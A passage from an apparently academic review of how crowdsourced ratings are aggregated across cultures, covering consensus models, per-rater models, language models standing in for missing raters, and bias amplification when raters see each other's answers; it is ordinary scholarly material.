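*Balancing Quality and Variation* did not measure whether the filters disproportionately removed genuine raters from particular cultures. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) describe fairness in combining crowd labels as largely unexplored. Their own work concerns fairness to the people being judged, not to the raters.

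The closest evidence on groups of raters comes from a simulation in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025). It used 150 artificial raters, about 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. The two groups had opposite true opinions on a chosen share of the items. As this share grew, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE still recovered the majority's opinions but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's.

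Much of this loss is unavoidable, because a single verdict cannot match both groups when they disagree. The simulation therefore does not show how much harm reliability weighting adds beyond that of majority voting. In the ten-text example, the weighting adds the loss of text 10.

Ueda and colleagues used real answers from the Moral Machine, but compared men with women instead of comparing countries. They took 18,528 choices between saving male and female characters, half made by men and half by women. Men's and women's answers did not differ noticeably, so the researchers altered some to make each sex favour its own. They then halved the number of women and tested which methods could still recover the balanced result. Giving the remaining women's votes more weight came closest, however strong the added bias was. Standard Dawid–Skene and its close variants made larger errors. Since the bias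 was artificial, the test shows how the methods respond to a group difference but not how much real groups lose.

### Mainstream answers and two votes out of three

Some dataset makers apply similar pressure by hand. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built the Re³Culture dataset, described in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, from 6,402 answers that people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore gave to questions about values. They asked participants for two answers to each question, one for what their community expects and one for their own view.

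Reviewers check that the community answers "broadly align with mainstream cultural values". They accept a view outside the mainstream if an identifiable group holds it. They send an answer back to its author for revision if it is clearly inaccurate or stereotypical, or if only a very small minority holds that view. The scorecard does not define "very small", so the decision depends on the reviewer's knowledge of the culture.

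This rule is reasonable because what a community expects is partly a question of fact, and a person who describes an expectation that almost nobody shares has probably made a mistake. The rule does not apply to participants' own views, so their dissent stays in the dataset. But a developer who trained a model only on the community answers would lose that dissent. Yao and colleagues themselves warn that such answers may leave out less visible perspectives and lag behind changes in what people personally value.

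Another rule works in the opposite direction, failing a participant's work at review if their personal and community answers are very similar on more than 80 per cent of questions. This catches people who copy one answer into both boxes, but it could also catch someone who agrees with nearly everything their community expects.

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, built a test of whether AI models know which social norms apply to everyone and which belong to a particular culture. They provisionally labelled each of 4,345 norms "universal" or "specific" and asked three annotators whether they agreed. They kept the 3,323 norms whose label at least two annotators confirmed and discarded the other 1,022.

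Liang and colleagues describe the discarded norms as ones on which three annotators could not agree. But each annotator could only agree or disagree with the proposed label, so three votes always produce a majority. If all three voted on every norm, the filter removed norms whose label at least two annotators rejected, including any that all three rejected.

In a sample of the discarded norms, the researchers found many about hospitality, respect for family and religious dietary rules, in which a widely shared value takes a local form. They call leaving these out "a feature rather than a defect". This is reasonable for a test with two possible answers, because marking a model wrong on a norm that fits neither label well would be unfair. But it also means that the test provides little information about such norms, which often matter when people from different cultures meet.

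The annotators were unanimous on 97.4 per cent of the norms that remain. This figure is high partly because of the filter, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Only 74.5 per cent of all the candidates had unanimous support for the proposed label. The team released the individual votes for the retained norms but not for the discarded ones, so other researchers cannot check how divided the annotators were about those.

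### Checks that do not depend on agreement

Leaving careless answers in the data also harms minorities. If only three raters from a culture judge an item, one who clicks at random can decide what appears to be that culture's majority view. Organisers need ways to identify careless raters that don't depend on agreement with other raters.

One option is to include questions with known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset about what people can see and hear in video clips, uses a trusted set of labels to give Dawid–Skene a better starting point. It also treats the team's own experts as reliable from the start, as if each already had a long record of correct answers. This is sensible for deciding whether a clip contains a barking dog, but if the question were whether a joke is offensive, it would make the experts' culture the standard for everyone else.

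An attention check avoids this problem by telling people which answer to choose. Yao and colleagues put four such checks in their questionnaires and made anyone who failed one redo that questionnaire. When participants ranked values by importance, reviewers looked for people whose rankings usually followed the order shown on the screen. They also required revision if a person spent less than eight minutes on more than half of the questions. These checks can catch repetitive behaviour that agreement scores miss.

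Checks that don't depend on agreement between raters can still affect cultures unequally. In the 45-country trolley study, participants in the Eastern and Southern clusters failed one attention check more than twice as often as those in the Western cluster. They may have been less attentive, or the wording may have been harder to follow in some languages. Yao and colleagues check that people answer oppositely worded statements in different directions, which could penalise people from cultures where agreeing with contradictory statements is more common. Organisers should therefore compare failure rates between cultures before they remove anyone. Letting people try again, as Yao and colleagues do, harms a small group less than deleting its answers.

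Asking the same question twice, some time apart, shows whether people answer consistently. B1 and B2 would pass easily if their views are stable. The threshold for removing raters has to allow for sincere changes of mind, which were common among villagers in Nicaragua who answered the same trolley problems twice. If a survey repeats ten two-option questions and accepts up to two changed answers, about 5 per cent of people who click at random would pass, and 7 per cent of sincere raters with a one in ten chance of changing each answer would fail.

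A rater who always clicks the same button would pass every check for consistent answers to repeated questions. Organisers can catch this by swapping the positions of the answers, or by asking first whether a text is offensive and later whether it is acceptable.

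## Statistical models that allow more than one right answer

Some statistical models estimate a separate answer key for each group, or separate tendencies for each rater, which keeps a smaller group's answers from being counted as errors. The oldest of these models comes from anthropology and originally used a single answer key for everyone.

### Grading a test without the answers

Anthropologists who ask people which diseases are contagious face the same problem that Dawid and Skene faced with patients' records. They don't know which answers are right by local standards, or which people know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the agreement between people, an approach called cultural consensus theory.

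The model assumes that one answer key applies to everybody and that people answer independently. Each person has a competence D, the probability of knowing the answer, which is the same for every question. People who don't know guess at random among L options. Two people i and j match if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess and happen to choose the same option. Adding these probabilities gives

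P(i and j match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

Researchers can calculate DᵢDⱼ, the product of two people's competences, from how often their answers match. For true–false questions, the product equals twice the match rate minus 1. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, so researchers need at least three people, who give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second person match on 74 per cent of questions, the first and third on 70 per cent, and the second and third on 65 per cent. The products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The first person's competence is √(0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.8, and the others' are 0.6 and 0.5. In larger groups, researchers look for the competences that best fit all the pairs.

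The models then estimate the answers, giving more weight to more competent people. Someone with a competence of 0.8 answers a true–false question correctly 90 per cent of the time, counting lucky guesses, compared with 60 per cent for someone with a competence of 0.2. If both answer "true", there is a 93 per cent chance that they are right. If they disagree, there is an 86 per cent chance that the more competent person is right.

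Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 general knowledge questions. Its estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with their real scores, and it identified the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a false statement about the star of *Spartacus* that most students believed. With only four students, two strong and two weak, it still identified 37.

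This efficiency could help small cultural groups. Nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle 95 per cent of true–false questions with 99 per cent confidence. But the group has to agree fairly well. The researchers give no guidance for an average competence below 0.5, because the assumptions probably fail much below that. At 0.5, an average of 75 per cent of the group gives the keyed answer. Culture A is that divided on one act, and a culture that divided on most acts would be at the limit.

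Like consensus-based assessment, the model is better suited to asking what a group considers wrong than whether an act is wrong. Romney and colleagues wrote that preferences would need other kinds of model, but their theory can still be useful for studying shared norms. In an earlier study, two of them and a third researcher predicted corporal punishment in people's families from how closely those people's views on disciplining children matched the shared view.

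### Testing for a single culture

Researchers need to check that everyone shares one answer key before trusting it. They put each pair's match rate, corrected for guessing, into a table with a row and a column for each person, then look for factors, which are patterns that account for the agreement. If everyone shares a key, the size of the first factor, called its eigenvalue, should be several times that of the second, and everyone should have a positive value on the first factor. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

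In Guatemala, 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious. The first factor accounted for 69 per cent of the variance and the second for 8 per cent, so these people shared one answer key. When 23 people said which diseases needed cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues suspected two cultures and analysed the other 12 people separately, but those 12 did not share a key either. Failing the test for a single key can mean that there are several cultures or that there is no consensus at all.

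A single answer key clearly fails to fit the ten texts from the example with three judges from A and two from B. Within each culture, the judges match on at least 80 per cent of texts. But each judge from A matches each judge from B on exactly 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Two factors, with eigenvalues of 2.36 and 2.00, fit the table perfectly. An analyst who fitted one key anyway would give both judges from B a competence of zero.

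The result depends heavily on which texts the judges see. If they also labelled ten texts on which all five agreed, the eigenvalues would be 3.58 and 1.07, a ratio of 3.3. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) treats a ratio above 3 as evidence of one shared culture. The panel would pass by that rule, the single key would match A's answers on texts 6–9, and B's answers would again look like errors. A dataset with many plainly harmless items can pass the test the same way. The 2026 paper applied the test to panels of four characters played by a language model. The panels passed easily in all 20 countries, with a median ratio above 22, although the characters disagreed on roughly a tenth of the moral dilemmas.

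### Several answer keys

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, let each person belong to one of several cultures with different keys. For answers on a continuous scale, the correlation between two people is

r(i, j) = r(i, i's key) × r(j, j's key) × r(i's key, j's key)

If two people share a culture, the last term is 1 and only their competences matter. If they belong to different cultures, they can both be highly competent and still disagree. The number of large factors suggests how many cultures there are. Researchers fit the model with different numbers of cultures and choose the smallest number that reproduces the pattern of factors. The model also estimates whether each person tends towards one end of the scale or avoids the extremes. Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, developed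 a version for ordinary rating scales.

Anders and colleagues simulated three cultures of 20 people each, with everyone answering 30 questions, and the model assigned all 60 people to the right culture. They report that it can find cultures with as few as six members if they answer 30 questions. However, they generated the simulated data from the model itself, so real groups of this size will be harder to find.

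They also warn that a second culture may not show up as a separate factor if it is much smaller than the first or has a similar key. Suppose the imaginary panel of 80 judges from A and 20 from B rates many acts, everyone is equally competent in their own culture, and the two keys correlate at 0.5. The first factor would be about six times as large as the second, and all 100 judges would have positive values on it. The panel would pass as a single culture in which B's judges seem only about 60 per cent as competent as A's, so an analyst relying on this test would probably conclude that a second key was unnecessary.

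Researchers have found two answer keys within a single country, a difference that grouping people by country would miss. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008), in *When there is more than one answer key*, studied what women and their carers in rural Bangladesh believed about severe bleeding after childbirth. They identified two sets of beliefs about its causes, signs and treatment, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained ones.

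### Finding groups in ratings of jokes, faces and food

The older models treat every question separately, so they can't predict a group's answer to a question that nobody has answered. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, addressed this with the infinite deep latent construct model. It takes in people's individual ratings and an embedding of each item, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text or image. Each culture has its own weights, and its consensus on an item is

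consensus of culture v on item k = embedding of k × weights of v

If a culture rates several jokes about doctors as funny, the model can predict that it will like a new one.

The researchers use a Dirichlet process so that they don't have to fix the number of cultures in advance. The process is like breaking a stick, where the first culture gets a random share, the second gets a random share of what remains, and so on, up to a cap that keeps the calculation manageable. The model then assigns each person to the culture that best explains their ratings, given their competence and use of the scale. A few large cultures have a higher prior probability than many small ones, so someone whose ratings fit two cultures about equally well tends to be placed in the larger one.

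Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 datasets in five domains. People rated how funny jokes were, how effective 293 individuals, some of them well known, were as leaders, how healthy foods were, how risky technologies and activities were, and how faces looked on 34 traits. They were not asked whether anything was morally right or wrong. Ratings of humour, leadership and a few facial traits, such as trustworthiness, are still evaluative. Ratings of risk and healthiness combine facts with judgements about what matters, and many of the facial traits, such as age and hair colour, are mainly descriptive.

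For items the model had not seen, the version with one culture predicted 33 per cent of the variation in ratings on average, and the version with several cultures predicted 41 per cent. The single-culture version was not the best fit for any of the 40 datasets, and the average number of cultures was almost five.

The groups may not be cultures in the usual sense, though. The largest improvements were for whether a face had long hair (from 26 to 55 per cent) and whether it was white (from 38 to 60 per cent). The model found seven "cultures" for long hair, but these people probably differed in how they used the scale rather than in their culture. For humour, where tastes could easily differ, the model found 12 groups but predicted no better than with one.

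The number of groups, and so the number of cultures an analyst might report, also depends on what else the model allows for. The full model produced six or seven groups from the leadership ratings. When the researchers removed its adjustment for how widely each person spread their ratings, the result was one group. When they instead assumed that everyone was equally competent, the result was ten.

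*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) deals more directly with questions of value. It applies a simpler model, also with no preset limit on the number of cultures, to a nationally representative American survey about responsible AI. It examines whether there is a consensus and where it is weakest.

### Learning each rater's tendencies

Another approach models each person rather than groups. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses 35,108 tweets on seven topics, labelled by 23 trained annotators for the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each foundation, the annotators marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither. Most tweets had three or four annotators, who often disagreed. They were judging which values a tweet expressed, not whether they shared them, so their disagreements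 are partly about how to read short, ambiguous texts.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) takes the traditional approach of combining labels from the same collection into a probability for one underlying truth. Ren and colleagues kept every label separate. They started with BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers, and added a layer that adjusts its prediction for each annotator. The simple version adds three numbers per annotator, one for each possible label. The larger version gives each annotator a separate set of several hundred weights.

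The researchers tested the models on new tweets, using the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most instances of a label and is usually right when it applies that label. BERT without the extra layer scored 62.6 on average, the simple version 66.8 and the larger version 72.8. The larger version's gain was greatest for purity (16.6 points) and smallest for fairness (5.2).

The baseline was trained on the same individual labels, so these figures do not show a gain over training on majority labels. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the baseline made one prediction per tweet for all the annotators and had to be wrong about some of them whenever they disagreed. In a separate test, Ren and colleagues trained BERT on combined labels and measured how well every model predicted the combined label. For the new models, they averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators. The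 simple version did about as well as BERT, but the larger one did much worse. The researchers attribute this to having the model predict how annotators would label topics they had never seen. They acknowledge that they have no good way to combine the individual predictions into one label.

The simple version shows each annotator's tendencies. Annotators 5 and 6, who had seen similar tweets, both tended to apply the label "harm" and avoid "care". On fairness, annotator 5 favoured "neither" and used the virtue label less, while annotator 6 did the reverse. A model that puts each person in one group for all questions, as Gürkan and Suchow's does within a dataset, cannot represent two people who are alike on one value and opposed on another.

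These tendencies may be labelling habits rather than moral outlooks. When the researchers replaced the learned numbers with a simple measure of how often each annotator used each label, the model predicted about equally well. They had no access to the annotators' backgrounds, so they could not test whether the tendencies were related to culture.

### Groups based on answers and groups based on countries

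An algorithm that groups people by how similar their ratings are will produce groups whose members agree with one another. A fairer test is to form the groups from other information and see whether their members also agree in their ratings. *D3CODE* does this by using an algorithm called K-means to group the people who rated its comments by their six scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

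Each of the eight regions had people in several of the six resulting clusters. But most members of the cluster that agreed most strongly with all the moral statements came from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab region. The cluster that agreed least was the smallest, and its members came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

The researchers then used the Group Association Index, which is above 1 when people agree more with their own group than with outsiders. Six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1, and none was below 1. Only one cluster had an index significantly above 1, though at 1.46 it was higher than any region's. Four clusters had indices between 0.97 and 1.05. The cluster that agreed least with the moral statements had an index of 0.75, which means its members agreed less with one another than with outsiders.

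Where people live was therefore usually a better predictor of whether they would agree on offensiveness than their cluster was. This is surprising, since most of the variation in ratings is between individuals in the same country. It may be because the clusters partly reflect how people use rating scales. The two most distinctive moral profiles belong to people who agreed with nearly everything and people who agreed with very little, and two people who both tend to give high ratings may be offended by different comments. Clustering people by their centred scores would test this. The most cohesive cluster does not help to settle the question, because the paper describes its members' agreement with the moral statements as high in one passage and low in another.

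Grouping raters by country also makes it easier to fill gaps, because organisers know where people live before they rate anything and can recruit from countries that are missing. They can't do this for a group that exists only as a pattern in the ratings. If nobody from a culture took part, no model can estimate its answer key.

### Whether a small minority's answers survive

Models with several keys protect dissent that enough people share. In the ten-text example, a model with two keys would label texts 6–9 "fine" for A and "offensive" for B, and the judges from B would no longer look unreliable. A minority of only a few people is less protected, because whether it gets a key can depend on the analyst's settings. A faster version of Gürkan and Suchow's method, for example, starts a new culture when someone's competence in their current one falls below a threshold the analyst chooses. A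 low threshold keeps the minority in the larger culture, where its members look less competent, while a high one can give careless raters cultures of their own.

People who dissent from their own culture lose influence even when the model finds the right groups. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, calculates the consensus as an average weighted by each person's competence, and competence depends on agreeing with the consensus. If the two judges in B who consider the act acceptable often disagreed with the rest of B, their answers would count for less than in a simple vote.

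A model of individual raters can preserve even a lone dissenter's views if she has labelled enough items for it to learn her tendencies. But Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for their 23 annotators into one label, weighting each annotator equally, so a lone dissenter would rarely have changed the result.

Two keys likewise leave open which answer to act on when readers from both cultures see the same text.

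## Language models as substitutes for missing raters

When a crowd has no raters from a culture, organisers could ask a language model to answer as people from that culture would, since it has learned from text written in many countries. Saakyan and colleagues tested this idea and a more modest one, in which the model is used to choose which items need human raters from that culture.

### Predicting four quadrants' verdicts

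In the first test, four small models predicted whether most people in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe. The 7,119 items came from DICES-990, CREHate and D3. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on about 65 per cent of the items, and prompted Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to imitate raters from the quadrants.

The researchers scored the predictions with F1, the measure that Ren and colleagues used for moral labels. Its formula uses precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe items that it finds):

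F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" can score fairly well on F1. Its recall is 1, and its precision is the share of items that are unsafe. If that share is 40 per cent, its F1 is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 0.57.

The four models beat this baseline on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. For D3's secular, survival quadrant and its traditional, self-expression quadrant, every model did about as well as the baseline or worse. Raters from these two quadrants are also scarce in the safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, so they are the raters for whom organisers would most need substitutes.

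Some of the models' measured errors may come from noise in the human ratings. A quadrant's verdict can depend on as few as three raters, so a model that predicted the population's view perfectly would still be scored wrong on some items. Larger models might also do better.

### Larger models and 90 societies

Language models estimated everyday American norms more accurately than most Americans did. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether this accuracy extends to differences between countries. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings from the survey of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies.

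The models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43 to 49 per cent of the real spread. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages was 0.23 to 0.33, or up to 0.40 after correcting for noise. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ over vulgar behaviour.

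Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the information or the prompts failed to draw it out. Prompts do matter, because Chae and colleagues found that models exaggerated the differences between countries when the prompt gave only a simulated person's country.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are newer than the models behind the 90-society results. They did not always beat a simple method that predicts answers from how similar the questions are in meaning. But the study used only English questions and did not compare cultures, so the newest models may be better at predicting answers across cultures than the 90-society results suggest.

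Organisers should also check whether a model fills the gap better than simpler methods do. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the model was given only a person's age and gender, its country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent gain.

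The average of neighbouring countries' real answers ranked countries about as well (0.55), and its typical error was much smaller, at 5.6 per cent of the answer scale compared with 18 per cent for the model with full personal profiles. Wang tested only two small open models, but the comparison suggests that someone with no raters from one country may do better to borrow answers from similar people elsewhere, as multilevel regression with poststratification does.

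Wang also found an error that could easily be mistaken for cultural ignorance. The model ranked countries in reverse order on 11 of the 42 questions, and on nearly all of those a higher number meant less agreement. Labelling both ends of the scale in words largely fixed the error.

### Model judges and raters in 12 countries

Developers already use language models to judge other models' behaviour, usually without specifying a culture. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) compared such judges with people. The name stands for "culturally-situated behavioral evaluations", which are tests of AI behaviour set in a particular country. Sixty people, five from each of 12 countries including India, Nigeria, Egypt and Germany, each read 31 short texts in English. They rated whether the AI in each text showed a fault such as political bias, stereotyping or encouraging a delusion (fully, partly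 or not at all).

The texts covered 11 underlying questions, and the majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others about some uses of stereotypes. Each country had five raters, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Gemini 3 Flash chose the human majority's label 67.7 per cent of the time. On weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.631 and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.633. The models agreed best with human raters in countries where those raters agreed with one another, such as Nigeria. In other countries, there may have been no clear local view for a model to match.

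Ayad and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Flash to score 13 models in conversations with and without a cultural setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 out of 10 for political bias when no country was specified, but 2.7 across the 12 countries. They conclude that culture-blind judges miss such shifts. However, the topics also changed, since conversations without a specified country tended to be about American party politics and the others about religion or colonial history. The gap is good evidence that a test without a cultural setting is a poor predictor of a model's behaviour in a particular country. Measuring how often a culture-blind judge is wrong would require people from each country to rate the same conversations.

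### Asking in the local language

A model might draw on a culture's own writing if asked in that culture's language. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 13 survey questions in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The model rated how justifiable acts such as divorce, bribery and political violence are, from 1 to 10. The researchers asked each question ten times per language, then averaged the answers for each country, weighting each language by how many of the country's respondents had used it.

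The model's answers varied with language but did not reproduce the pattern of moral distances between countries found in the surveys. Western and non-Western countries were closer together than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Most of the narrowing came from homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, on which the model's answers clustered in the range typical of Western countries. Countries were further apart on political violence than in the surveys.

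The method explains some of the compression. The prompts did not name a country, so countries that share a language received the same answers. Mexico's simulated views are identical to Argentina's and almost identical to Spain's. For Kenya, 86 per cent of the simulated views come from the English answers that also represent Britain. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is also old and small.

Eriksson and colleagues avoided the first problem by naming the society and changing only the language of the prompt. Across 16 societies and 30 scenarios, local languages raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall in spread. But when they tried four languages for each of four societies, the extra variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the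 difference between them in either English or Arabic.

Changing the prompt language can also replace one default culture with another. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, wrote 100 questions about food, festivals, etiquette and other customs without specifying a culture. When they asked in Chinese, 38 to 48 per cent of answers leaned towards East Asian customs, depending on the method, and 8 to 14 per cent still leaned towards Western ones.

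### Debates between simulated cultures

Tan and colleagues tried to correct this with a debate between five copies of a model, each playing a character from a different region. The African character, for example, is a 30-year-old woman in Nairobi who works in public health. Each copy answers the question, reads the others' answers and revises its own to find common ground. The model then combines the five revised answers into one.

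The debate cut the share of East Asian answers to Chinese questions to 20 or 21 per cent. For GPT-4o in English, the share of answers rated free of cultural bias rose from 47.6 to 57.6 per cent, averaged over eight model judges, but one judge rated 11 per cent of the debated answers unbiased and another 99 per cent. When judges playing different cultures voted, the share rose from 69 to 86 per cent, but ties counted as "no bias". No human raters scored the answers.

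Even if the scores are right, neutrality is the wrong goal for a substitute rater. A stand-in for a Kenyan should give the answer a Kenyan would give, but the characters in this debate are told to turn cultural details into general principles. In one test, a third round of debate reduced the share of unbiased answers from 80 to 64 per cent, which Tan and colleagues attribute to excessive smoothing. *More Is Not More* (2026) cites other evidence that model agents tend to seek consensus and that seeing one another's answers makes their opinions less varied.

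### The average and the dissenters

A language model that substitutes for a culture's raters would also have to reproduce their disagreements. When Altinisik and colleagues asked three Arabic speakers to rate an AI's answer about whether a man can marry two women at once, two gave it 1 out of 5 and the third gave it 5. One simulated Arab rater cannot reproduce that split, and simulating a hundred may not reproduce it either if the model gives its best guess for each.

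In the imaginary panel, a model that was given only each judge's culture and predicted the most likely answer would predict "acceptable" for every judge from A and "wrong" for every judge from B. In a population that is half A and half B, the share answering "wrong" would fall from 57.5 per cent to 50, so losing the dissenters would also distort the average.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, examined 10,000 simulated answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries. The most accurate of 16 models, which Ziaei had fine-tuned on other questions from the survey, matched 57.9 per cent of people's answers. But its answers within a country had, on average, only half the spread of the real ones. It reproduced 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread in the five Western countries, 16 per cent in Ethiopia and 11 per cent in Nigeria. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model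 reproduces disagreement, because always giving each country's most common answer would have matched 63.2 per cent of people's answers with no spread at all.

The model answered "never" for all 1,544 people when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. That was the most common answer among real respondents, but the average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o also gave the same answer for everyone. A developer may well want a model to condemn wife-beating, but when the model is simulating survey respondents, doing so hides how many people disagree.

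Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model makes a best guess from a short description of a person. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses would keep about 31 per cent of the spread on average. The model kept even less for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so its guesses probably missed differences that the descriptions did reveal.

Training seems to be part of the reason the model's answers vary too little, especially for non-Western countries. An early version of the same model, before developers trained it to follow instructions, gave answers that varied slightly too much, by the same amount for Western and other countries. The first stage of that training reduced the spread to 81 per cent of the real figure in Western countries and 43 per cent elsewhere. Making the fine-tuned model's output more random hardly helped. Asking GPT-4o for the whole distribution of answers and then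 sampling from it restored the spread in answers about wife-beating, but accuracy fell by 12 points.

Models may capture dissent better when it is well known. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that models simulating Singapore reproduced less than a quarter of the real spread of opinion on average, but about two thirds on homosexuality, a familiar controversy there.

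Language models are much worse at identifying who dissents. Within countries, the median correlation between Wang's simulated and real answers was at most 0.03, while a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for offensiveness and safety ratings, including those in D3. No single characteristic, such as region or age, explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation between people rating the same item, and telling models about raters' backgrounds barely improved predictions for individuals.

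Telling models about raters' backgrounds improved their predictions for groups, especially when the models reasoned about how the background might matter. But models without special training still had a mean squared error of at least 0.23 for groups, and predicting that half of every group would be offended can never give an error above 0.25. Training reduced the error to about 0.18.

A standard check against human raters may not reveal that a model ignores a minority. In simulations with a large and a small group of raters, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that its test usually passed a model that followed the large group and rarely passed one that followed the small group. The paper recommends variants of the test for developers who want to represent each group, but developers still need some raters from a missing culture to check a model that substitutes for them.

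### Choosing which items people should rate

When a model only selects items, people still make the judgements. In their second test, Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and DeBERTa to distinguish culturally sensitive comments in D3, which most people in exactly one quadrant would call unsafe, from comments that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma's F1 was 0.72 and DeBERTa's was 0.71. Half the comments were sensitive, so always answering "sensitive" would have scored about 0.67. Gemma's improvement over the baseline was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

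Sensitive comments are much rarer in practice than in the balanced test. Suppose a classifier finds 75 per cent of the sensitive comments in that test and 69 per cent of its flags are right, an F1 of 0.72. Among 1,000 comments, 100 of them sensitive and the rest safe to everyone, it would find 75 of the sensitive ones and wrongly flag about 300 others. People would have to rate 38 per cent of the comments to find 75 per cent of the sensitive ones. This is about twice as efficient as choosing comments at random, so it could be worthwhile when raters from a culture are scarce.

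The true benefit could be larger, because perhaps a third of the comments labelled sensitive are wrongly labelled, and these errors limit the score any classifier can reach. Training on sensitive comments also helped the models recognise plainly unsafe ones, but training on plainly unsafe comments did not help them recognise sensitive ones. The training needs comments that people from several quadrants have already rated, so it can help when a culture has few ratings but not when it has none.

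Organisers without such ratings could send people the items on which different models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses this method to direct the work of human experts. In its tests, agreement was higher between different expert roles played by one model (kappa of 0.68 to 0.90) than between different models playing the same expert (0.48 to 0.64). If cultural roles work the same way, disagreement between models may mainly reflect how companies built them, and the items on which they disagree may not be the ones that divide cultures.

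## Letting raters learn from one another

Organisers can also let raters see one another's answers and reconsider their own. A rater who doesn't know that "pikey" is a slur could learn from the others' votes that a comment using it is hateful. But raters who have seen one another's answers no longer judge independently, and a bias that most of them share can grow as they influence one another.

### How a shared bias grows

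Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, studied both effects with a task that has a right answer. People looked at 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. Some of them first saw how eight earlier participants had answered. In the researchers' model, the probability of answering "green" is

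P(green) = 1 / (1 + e^−[α(k − n/2) + γ + β])

Here k of the n earlier participants answered "green", and α is the weight a person gives to each earlier participant's vote. The term γ is the evidence in the picture, and β is the person's own bias towards green.

In their first experiment, Hardy and colleagues estimated α at 0.232 and the average bias of people working alone at 0.268. With these values, if a picture is so evenly balanced that γ is zero, a person working alone answers "green" 57 per cent of the time. A person who sees that six of eight earlier participants answered "green" gives that answer 68 per cent of the time. If the first eight people work alone and each later wave of eight sees the average result of the wave before, the share answering "green" rises from 57 to 60 per cent, then 61, and levels off at about 62, although nobody's own bias has changed. The same process amplifies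 the evidence in the picture, so sharing answers can make people more accurate and more biased at the same time.

The bias grows because the model assumes that people rely on others' answers without allowing for the bias behind them. This happens even when they trust one another only slightly. By the model's formula, a weight of 0.232 means that people behaved as if each earlier answer had a 53 per cent chance of being right, though participants working alone were right about 61 per cent of the time.

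### The first experiment with coloured dots

To create a bias, the researchers paid participants a small bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. They also paid a bonus for each correct answer, so participants gained nothing by choosing the wrong colour. The researchers recruited 2,400 participants in waves of eight.

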